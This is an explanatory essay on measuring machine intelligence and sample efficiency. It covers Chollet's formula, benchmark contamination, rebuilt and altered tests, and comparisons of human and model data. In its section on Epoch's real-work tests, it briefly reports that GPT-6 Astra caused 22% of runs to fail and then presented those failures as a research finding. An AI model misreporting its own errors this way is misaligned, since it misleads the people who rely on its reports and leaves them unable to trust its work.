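Chollet describes this as the share of the solution that R explains, but his formula gives the share that R leaves unexplained. In his example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if x is above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

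This version of generalisation difficulty (GD) does not account for what the developers knew and built into the system. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success on situations new to both the system and its developers. To measure its difficulty, he also conditions on the initial system, so GD becomes H(S | R, initial system) / H(S). If the initial system already contains the solution, the difficulty is zero.

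### The ratio

The core of the measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × GD / (P + E)]

Value weights the task by how much the evaluator cares about it, and skill is the threshold the system has to reach. GD is the developer-aware version of generalisation difficulty. The full formula also averages over possible curricula and gives no credit for those that leave the system below the threshold, so an unreliable learner scores lower.

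Here is the ratio for two systems of equal skill on one task, with invented values.

| | GD | Priors | Experience | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| System B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

A and B would tie on an ordinary benchmark and on a count of training experience, but the ratio puts A almost seven times higher. B's built-in knowledge lowers its ratio by increasing the denominator and limiting the numerator. GD cannot exceed 1 − P, apart from small constants, so B's GD could be at most 0.4.

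By Chollet's definition, a system can discover a broad theory from data and still score zero. Given enough pendulum measurements, the shortest program that reproduces them is the physicist's law. That law also gives the right period at four metres, so the task has no generalisation difficulty and finding the law earns no credit. Chollet accepts the general point, holding that a learner which only finds the simplest fit to the past is unprepared for a future that differs from it. But finding the simplest fit can be very hard, and it is a large part of what scientists do. Although a high ratio is evidence of adaptability, a low one therefore does not show that a system failed to find a compact theory.

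### Does pre-training count as a prior or as experience?

Chollet assumed, for simplicity, that a learner starts each task with only its built-in priors. A pre-trained model does not fit this assumption, because it learned its priors from data. The table applies three ways of counting to one imaginary model that masters a new task from a few examples.

| Treatment of pre-training | GD | Priors | Experience | Ratio |
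|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 |
| A prior (the clock starts after it) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Experience (the clock starts before it) | 0.2 | 0 | 6.1 | 0.03 |

A report that mentions only "ten examples" ignores pre-training and makes the model look very intelligent. The gap between 0.29 and 0.03 comes from slow learning. If the network had learned each relevant fact the first time it saw it, pre-training would add 0.6 to its experience and the ratio would still be 0.29, because the formula adds priors and experience together. The table assumes that the network needed ten encounters with each fact, which adds 6 instead. GD stays at 0.2, assuming that the shortest program for the pre-training text contains much the same knowledge as the trained model.

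One argument for calling pre-training a prior is that people inherit one too. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) asks whether humans really learn from a few examples if evolution has given them something like a pre-trained model. How we judge human learning also depends on how much we attribute to this inheritance. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that anyone who believes humans have a strong built-in prior for language will be less impressed that they learn it so much faster than chimpanzees. There is also a practical argument, which is that users start working with a model after its pre-training and want to know how quickly it will learn something new.

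The argument for counting pre-training as experience rests on what the data contain. *Towards a neural architecture of language* (2022) objects that the pre-training of GPT models is specific to a language, whereas the ability that evolution gave humans is not. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) similarly distinguishes pre-training, a form of learning that gives a network a head start on later tasks, from "prior-training", which teaches it how to learn. The paper concedes that pre-training also changes how a network learns.

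*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes an experiment that separates prior knowledge from experience. A model was pre-trained only on artificial sequences, with no natural-language text, and then read real languages. Its predictions improved steadily from 8 bits per byte, which is uniform guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. The model learned everything it knew about any particular language during this reading, so its pre-training clearly counts as prior knowledge. Ordinary language models can't be separated this clearly. *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023) says it is an unanswered question which parts of their learning correspond to evolution and which to infancy, and that both comparisons are weak.

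Evaluators should decide when to start counting samples based on what they want to know. Counting from before pre-training measures training-time sample efficiency, while counting from afterwards measures test-time sample efficiency, provided that the evaluator also accounts for the priors. Chollet set a stricter rule that systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take it. Applied literally, this rule would exclude almost every current language model.

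### Objections to the definition

No computer program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, and Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that none can approximate it to within a fixed margin. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes this length by at most a constant, which theorists usually treat as harmless, but Gurevich shows that the constant can greatly change a ratio such as GD. Suppose H(S | R) is 1 and H(S) is 100, so that GD is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million units longer, GD becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, and the same task moves from nearly the lowest difficulty to nearly the highest. Goodman's "green" and "grue" raised the same problem, that simplicity depends on the vocabulary one starts with.

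The example is extreme, and Gurevich accepts that one could, in principle, choose a fixed language with little knowledge built in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) answers a related worry about prediction by arguing that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and that adding prior knowledge to the input makes short sequences long. This argument helps little here, because many test puzzles have short solutions and putting everyone's knowledge into the input would remove the quantity Chollet wants to count.

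Chollet replies that he meant his formula as a useful guide, not as the one true definition. He thought it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, and advised evaluators to compare systems with similar priors instead. Gurevich, too, thinks the approach does not really depend on the mathematics. Defending the approach this way keeps its ideas but means giving up a numerical score. Even Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), was released without a measure of its generalisation difficulty.

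The choice of tasks and their weights is also subjective, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system's ratio is 1.5 on puzzles and 0.1 on translation, while another's is 0.5 on both. With equal weights, the first leads 0.8 to 0.5. If translation counts four times as much as puzzles, it trails 0.38 to 0.5. Chollet acknowledges this subjectivity but argues that no measure can avoid it, because every intelligence has a limited range. For example, people are very good at finding short routes through a few towns, but worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules at finding the longest route. He therefore chose tasks that matter to humans, the only range he thought researchers could meaningfully assess.

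A comparison with people then requires a list of what people know from birth. Chollet took his from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that credits infants with four systems of expectations:

- Objects hold together, persist and act on each other by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

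The list is not settled. Gurevich quotes the psychologists Spelke and Kinzler, who suggested a possible fifth system for social partners. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a report on a newer benchmark of unfamiliar games, lists basic physics separately and leaves out counting. Chollet conceded that the exact contents of innate knowledge are an open problem and said that tests should change as psychologists learn more. He also argued that the list should be short, because evolution passes on information slowly and only about features of the world that stay stable for a very long time. For the same reason, he expected most innate knowledge to be old and shared with other primates.

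### A measure without humans

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had tried to avoid a human reference point altogether. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game, that sends the agent observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the algorithmic complexity of the environment, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

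Deep Blue would get a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is only one environment among many. A simple program that records which actions have earned rewards in the past would do better. Broad prior knowledge would still raise the score a lot, because the formula doesn't adjust for it. Legg and Hutter were asked about a gigantic table containing the right response to everything, and they answered that they did not care how an agent achieved its results. Agents that learn quickly score higher because they start collecting rewards earlier, but the amount of computation they use makes no difference.

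Υ is also uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of programs, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical version. The deeper problem is again that the choice of language determines the weights. Legg and Hutter expected this choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without such a restriction the measure is "entirely subjective". They put most of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from a chosen behaviour. With these weights, any behaviour that a computer can carry out can score close to the maximum, however foolish it is.

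*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify their weights. Their definition therefore still depends on a subjective choice, even though it does not refer to humans. Chollet's formula also depends on one, but there the choice is an explicit list of tasks and values that critics can dispute.

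### What researchers can use in practice

Since nobody can calculate either measure, researchers try to hold priors and experience constant instead, for example by giving all systems the same amount of training data. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, limits data because quantity is the models' most obvious advantage over people, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). A limit on data does not control the starting point. In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) gave a network a pattern of connections inherited from a simulated evolutionary stage, then trained it on 100 million tokens. The network matched or beat two closely matched control models. Using the same number of tokens also does not control for how relevant the text is to the test or how much computation each system uses on it.

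Another approach is to set tasks that require only a stated list of priors, as ARC does with coloured grids. This removes the advantage of knowing facts or languages, but a system can still bring more than the listed priors, such as practice on thousands of similar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 also needed a check that its games differed from one another, and used a workable substitute for relative complexity. Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The check can miss an overlap, because a shorter shared program may exist that nobody has found.

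Hidden tasks come closest to enforcing developer-aware generalisation, since developers cannot build in answers to tasks they have not seen, though they can still prepare for that type of task. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had been trained heavily, deliberately or not, on the kind of task in its first two benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, it made the hidden games unlike the public ones and gives official scores only to systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark. Outsiders can hardly verify this when a company keeps its training data secret.

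Human baselines show that a task can be learned from the information given, and they provide a standard for judging the machine's result. They don't control for people's prior experience, since an adult who has played many video games is not a beginner at a new one. The choice of people also matters. For the original ARC, Chollet checked only that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each task.

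Chollet's ratio, if anyone could calculate it, would rule out more relevant prior data as the cause of a higher score. It would also rule out contamination, because stored answers would count as priors. It would not rule out extra computation, which Chollet left as an optional addition, and it would account for a harness only if the evaluator counted that software as part of the system. The practical substitutes rule out less. Hidden tasks rule out contamination by the test items themselves, as long as they stay hidden. Equal training data rules out a larger quantity of data, but not data that is more relevant. Neither stated priors nor human baselines can rule out any of the four causes on their own.

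## Checking benchmark gains with new and altered test items

Measuring a system's priors and experience requires access to its training, which outsiders rarely have, but they can change the test. Most published scores come from fixed benchmarks, whose items or task type stay the same while developers build systems to solve them. If a higher score reflects a better learner, most of the gain should remain when evaluators replace or alter the items.

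### How a fixed benchmark loses its meaning

A model can repeat answers from its training data. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy items are more likely to appear there word for word, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. The few hard items may then be the only ones that still separate good models from bad, but they count no more than the others in the average score.

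Reporting the best of many variants also inflates a score, especially on a short test. Suppose a laboratory tries fifty variants on the same 1,000 questions, and each would get 80% right in the long run. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.3 points. If the variants err independently, the best of the fifty will score about 83% on average, but 80% on new questions. The inflation shrinks to about 0.9 points with 10,000 questions, and it also shrinks if the variants tend to make the same mistakes.

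Developers can also prepare a model for the type of task without using any test items. *Task Contamination* (2023) compares Alpaca and Vicuna, two models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. One task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna, whose fine-tuning data contained 33 examples of this task, did 10.6% better on it than LLaMA. Alpaca, whose data contained none, did 3.1% better. The two models differ in other ways, so the 33 examples may not explain the whole difference. But an evaluator who puts a few examples in Vicuna's input cannot treat them as the only ones it has learned from.

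Some benchmarks are flawed to begin with. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to assess the other four.

### Rebuilding the test

The most direct check is to build a new test set by the same method as the original. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues took new images from the original sources, gave labellers the original instructions, and collected 2,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran a decade of published models on the new images.

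| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model was less accurate on the new tests, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When an ImageNet answer counted as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses, the drop equalled about five years of progress. But the models ranked in almost the same order as before, and each extra point on the original test went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

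Recht and colleagues considered three possible contributions to the drop:

extra error on the new test = effect of tuning on the old test + difference between the two sets of images + chance

Chance is too small to explain the drop in accuracy on the new test, because 10,000 images are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one point. If tuning on the old test were the cause, it should have inflated the later models' scores most, since they came after years of trial and error on the same images. Their gains over earlier models should then have shrunk on the new test. Their gains grew instead, so the researchers concluded that the new images were probably harder.

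Their simple statistical model explains how harder images can produce this pattern. Its most basic version assumes that a model with skill s gets a share Φ(s − μ) of the images right, where μ is the difficulty of the images and Φ uses the normal curve to convert s − μ into a proportion. If two models score 98% and 80%, raising μ by 0.4 lowers their scores to 95% and 67%. The order stays the same and the weaker model loses more, even though the example involves no cheating or memorisation.

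Small choices in collecting photographs can greatly change a test's difficulty. Recht and colleagues asked crowd workers which candidate photographs showed a given object, and recorded the share of workers who selected each one. They used correctly labelled photographs from the same source to build three versions of the ImageNet test, with average shares of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. Compared with the original test, average model accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first version, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third.

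The version with the big drop was supposed to match the original, whose images had an average share of 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was biased. Each share came from a small number of workers, so a few chance votes could make an unclear photograph seem clear. After remeasuring the shares and correcting for the bias, they could account for all but 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost.

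The stable ranking is good evidence that the methods had really improved. It is better evidence of sample efficiency than most benchmark results, because these models generally learned from the same set of training images. On the new ImageNet test, PNASNet beat AlexNet by 28 points with no more labelled photographs, which is a vertical gain on the learning curve, although it used far more computation.

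The ranking does not rule out every effect of test reuse. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the order would be unchanged if years of tuning had raised all scores equally. The ranking also does not show that the models had learned what makes something a cat or a car. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for models as on the original images, which suggests that the models relied on details that people ignore.

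Language models have no common training set, so leaks of test problems into training data are a bigger worry for them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made a new version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote 2,108 problems without using language models. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded those with conflicting answers. The team then removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205 in the final test, GSM1k.

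The team checked more carefully than most that the new test was no harder than GSM8K. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so could not have been trained on it, did about equally well on both tests.

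Accuracy on the new problems in GSM1k was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which is consistent with having memorised part of it. But even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, yet it still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times its parameters.

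The leading models may have avoided the drop because their developers removed test items more carefully, or because the models had become good enough not to need them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. We can infer little about sample efficiency from either explanation, because GSM1k has the same kind of problem as GSM8K, so a model that had practised on a vast number of school problems would also do well on it.

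Two years later, contamination was still distorting comparisons. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models (models straight after pre-training) on 20 benchmark entries. It gives no credit for leaked items and leaves the rest of the score unchanged.

| Model | Original average | Leaked items at zero |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
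| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. Its score falls from 100 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 91 to 17 on GSM8K. The correction can understate a model's ability, because the model may be able to solve items it has also seen. Phi-2 shows that a contaminated model can do fairly well on new problems, so 17 is a lower limit on what ERNIE would have scored on GSM8K without the leak. A rebuilt test would give a better estimate. Two other models kept nearly all of their scores, so high scores are possible without leaks.

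### Altering the items

Writing a thousand new problems takes more work than changing old ones. One GSM8K problem describes a man who writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and asks how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If the letters have five pages and go to three friends four times a week, the answer is 3,120. A model can solve the altered problem if it has learned the method, but not if it has only memorised "624".

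A computer can fill in new numbers every time someone runs the test, so no version has to appear twice. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model could memorise the method for the letter problem and solve every variant, yet be unable to solve a problem that combines the same operations differently.

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced in 2024. They turned GSM8K problems into templates and found that scores fell when only the numbers changed. When they added a sentence that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, scores fell by up to 65%. They took this as a sign that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

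Scores may also drop after an alteration because the altered item is harder. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models do worse with larger numbers even when the problem is otherwise identical, so they matched the sizes of the answers in GSM1k. An irrelevant sentence also makes an item harder, because the reader must decide what to leave out, and people learn from school problems to expect that every number matters. To separate added difficulty from memorisation, an evaluator needs a control group that has never seen the originals. If people or older models in that group also do worse on the altered items, memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

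Changing the rules is a more demanding test. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 35 = 62, but in base nine, where one carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 63. Someone can adapt to the new base if they understand why carrying works, but not if they have only memorised sums. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave language models a range of such counterfactual tasks. The models did better than chance, but consistently worse than on the familiar versions.

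This is closer to a test of whether a model holds a theory, but the result is still ambiguous. People who understand addition are slower and less accurate in base nine because they haven't practised it and must suppress their base-ten habits. A gap between the two versions therefore shows that practice matters, and only a score near chance on the new version would suggest that the model had learned no general rule. Both studies also tested models that are now several generations old.

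A newer audit, *CleanScore* (2026), rewords questions without changing what they ask. For the benchmarks and models it covers, rewording made no difference within stated bounds. This is only weak evidence that the models were uncontaminated, because rewording can expose memorised phrases, but a model may also have memorised the substance of a question. When the researchers deliberately leaked test items to models, one model learned nearly a fifth of them, yet it still scored higher on the reworded questions than on the originals, the opposite of what contamination would be expected to produce.

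### Giving every model the same preparation

Neither new nor altered items correct for a model's practice at the type of task being tested. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that such practice is legitimate and probably impossible to detect or forbid. For example, developers mix questions and answers into pre-training data, or choose the data that give the best benchmark results. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. Their remedy is to give every model the same practice at the type of task before testing it.

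They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. They tested them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and fitted

A = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θN

A is a model's accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing and C is the computation used in pre-training. The constant c is the point where models begin to beat guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models after allowing for computation.

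Before any extra training, the newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the lead was 0.5 points on both, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, which suggests that the newer ones had already had much of this kind of training.

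Two further experiments support that reading. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the larger older models on the same data and compared them with the unmodified older models. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 and 22.3 points, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. Both leads fell to 0.6 points once all the models had received the extra training.

The other experiment changed only the format of the questions. It used ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Both usually score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had almost no lead in this usual format.

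| Test | Lead in the usual format | Lead as multiple choice | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

When the researchers listed the possible answers and asked the models to choose one, newer models gained a lead of more than 11 points on the same questions. The lead disappeared after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from other tests. If newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats. On MMLU, switching from multiple choice to probable continuations cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not know much more.

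Progress over time also looks smaller when all models get the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy at each level of computation, first for the older models and then for all models, and measured the area between the two lines. Fine-tuning reduced this area to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Abilities also seemed to appear with less pre-training computation. After 64,000 practice questions, models began to beat guessing on MMLU with about a twentieth as much.

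It is less clear how much this shows about sample efficiency. The comparison holds computation constant, not data, and many of the newer models had fewer parameters and more training text than the older ones. It also fine-tunes every model on so many examples that a model that learns slowly can catch up with one that learns quickly. If the newer models could master multiple-choice questions from 100 examples and the older ones needed 10,000, both would look equal after 100,000. To detect such a difference, an evaluator would have to plot a learning curve for each model, measuring accuracy at many points during fine-tuning.

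The results may also depend on the training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same base model on different collections of reasoning problems can produce substantially different scores. The standard training data for MMLU, for instance, mostly concern reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The paper proposes replacing this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set. This removes the arbitrary choice of training data, but the added computation at test time makes another of the four causes harder to isolate.

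### Work outside public tests

Evaluators can avoid public benchmarks by using tasks from their own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. People graded the results against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The two best models of October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average.

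The requirements that models failed to meet tended to be the difficult ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that a model could do 65% of the job. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models under study. The systems generally did better on well-defined tasks such as programming, and worse where they had to use judgement or infer a style from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphics.

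The next round showed that models with similar benchmark averages can perform differently on hand-graded work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November the two models were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On the hand-graded work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Neither model met the standard for employees on any task.

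Two models can reach the same average with different strengths. In the previous generation, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. If Epoch's work draws more on the skills that Claude models are good at, a gap will appear without any inflated scores. This is a simpler possible explanation than GPT-6.2 Astra owing more of its index score to preparation for tests.

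The test is also small, so a few tasks can shift its average. Its contents change too. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. This is sensible if the aim is to find out what remains to be automated, but later averages can then stay flat while models improve. People grade the work, so the result also depends on their standards and on whether they can keep them constant.

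Scores have risen on other tests that rely on human judgement. For the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare a system's work on real freelance projects with that of a paid professional. The best system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the index came out. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. This sixfold rise is hard to attribute to memorised answers, since a client's project has no single answer to memorise. It could still come from training on similar work or from the newer models' better agent software.

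### Open problems

Solutions to open mathematical problems cannot leak, because nobody has found them yet. These problems also have no maximum score, which is useful now that leading models score close to the maximum on some fixed tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics questions, and adds that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008, and that it had the proof by the third day.

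These results refute the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read. The system had no proof to copy, since people had tried for 18 years without finding one. The training data may well contain the individual techniques used in such a proof, but human mathematicians also learn existing techniques, and combining them in new ways is a normal part of mathematical discovery.

But a proof differs from an induction from few observations, because the definitions and axioms already determine the answer and the difficulty is finding steps that lead to it. The physicist's law for the pendulum went beyond the measurements, so another measurement could have refuted it. A correct proof rules out "grue" alternatives to the theorem. Since each step can be checked, a system can also make a very large number of attempts and discard the failures, so more computation can substitute for better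 judgement.

Mathematics does involve induction, as when someone computes a few cases, notices a pattern and conjectures a general rule. A test of sample efficiency could count how many cases a system needs before it proposes the right rule. A system that proves a conjecture people stated in 2008 doesn't have to find the rule from cases. Its success rate is also hard to estimate without knowing how many problems it attempted, and there is no count of the relevant mathematics in its training data for either the successes or the failures.

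The four checks exclude different causes of a higher score, as the table shows.

| Check | More relevant data beforehand | Contamination or selection | More computation or a better harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt test | Only if the systems share their training data | Yes, for gains that survive on equally hard new items | No |
| Altered items | No | Only memory of the exact wording or numbers | No |
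| Equal preparation | Only practice at the type of task | No | Only pre-training computation, if the analysis adjusts for it |
| Private work and open problems | No | Yes, if the tasks and answers stay unpublished until the test | No |

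## Training language models on a limited amount of text

Researchers can use new test items to confirm that a gain is real, but not to measure how much data it required. They can fix that amount in advance by training language models on limited text. Much of the interest in these experiments comes from comparing models with people, who learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that models use.

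### How much language people and models take in

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over eighteen years of sixteen-hour days, this comes to 210 million words, or roughly 200 million tokens. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the gap close to a millionfold. The psychologist Michael Frank estimated in 2023 that models received 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, has described the gap as about a thousandfold.

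These estimates differ so much partly because it is unclear what to count. The table divides the sizes of two training sets from Patel's range by three counts of human experience. The second is the generous estimate that Lee and colleagues cite for ten years of language. The third lies within Patel's range for everything the senses take in.

| Human experience | Against 10 trillion tokens | Against 200 trillion tokens |
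|---|---|---|
| Language to adulthood: 200 million tokens | 50,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Ten years of language, generously: 1.4 billion | 7,000× | 140,000× |
| All the senses to adulthood: 50 billion | 200× | 4,000× |

These ratios compare learners that reach different levels of performance, so they don't measure how much more data a model needs to match a person. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming, and no adult has learned all of that from 200 million tokens. A proper comparison would measure how much data each learner needs to reach the same level in one skill, such as English grammar. The ratios probably overstate the gap for skills that most adults have.

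### What the comparison leaves out

One objection is that evolution did the pre-training for people. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome's three billion letters need only two bits each, so the true figure is under one gigabyte. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the quantities that a learner tries to reduce.

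This reply rules out inherited parameters, but a useful prior can be far smaller than the network that grows from it. Kotar and Tuckute, for example, gave their network an inherited pattern of connections. Good settings and loss functions are priors too. Evolution may therefore explain part of the gap without having stored any facts about the world. But in that case people inherited a better way of learning, which is what the comparison was meant to detect.

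Another objection is that children see, hear and touch things while they learn words. If all this counts as data, Patel's estimate for a childhood rises to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He answers that blind and deaf people lack much of this input and have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The example of blind people is persuasive, since vision supplies most of the raw sensory data, but the example of deaf people is weaker. Patel argues that those who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but sign languages are full languages, and deaf children who get no accessible language early on often have lasting difficulties. The evidence suggests that people can do without most sensory input, but not that they could learn the meanings of words from text alone.

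Brain size is a third possible explanation. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel puts the leading models at about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less text, but under the Chinchilla formula even an infinitely large model would reduce the amount needed by less than a factor of ten.

That formula describes models that read their text once, with ordinary training settings. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) at the company Q Labs argue that people learn under very different conditions. If a synapse counts as a parameter, a person has about 500,000 parameters for every token, while Chinchilla's rule prescribes one parameter for every 20 tokens. The two ratios differ by a factor of ten million. The researchers suggest that much larger networks, trained differently, could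 narrow the gap in sample efficiency between models and people. However, a synapse may not be equivalent to one parameter, and experiments with changed training settings have so far found only modest improvements in sample efficiency from size alone.

People also reread, rehearse and think over what they have experienced, so they may process each word far more than a word count reflects. This adds computation but no new observations. If it explains much of the human advantage, models should be able to do the same by training on the same text many times.

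Some researchers think these objections explain most of the gap. In an online debate in 2026, they pointed out that a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move. Patel counts those years too, and still finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data. Other critics argued that if earlier experience explained the whole gap, engineers could train an existing learning algorithm on many years of varied video, games and reading, then on thirty hours of driving, and get a competent driver, which nobody has done.

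Defenders of the first view replied that a network large enough to learn this way might not fit in a car's computer. They also accepted that some algorithmic ideas are missing. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much the missing methods differ from current ones, and whether they would need more or less computation.

### New skills after pre-training

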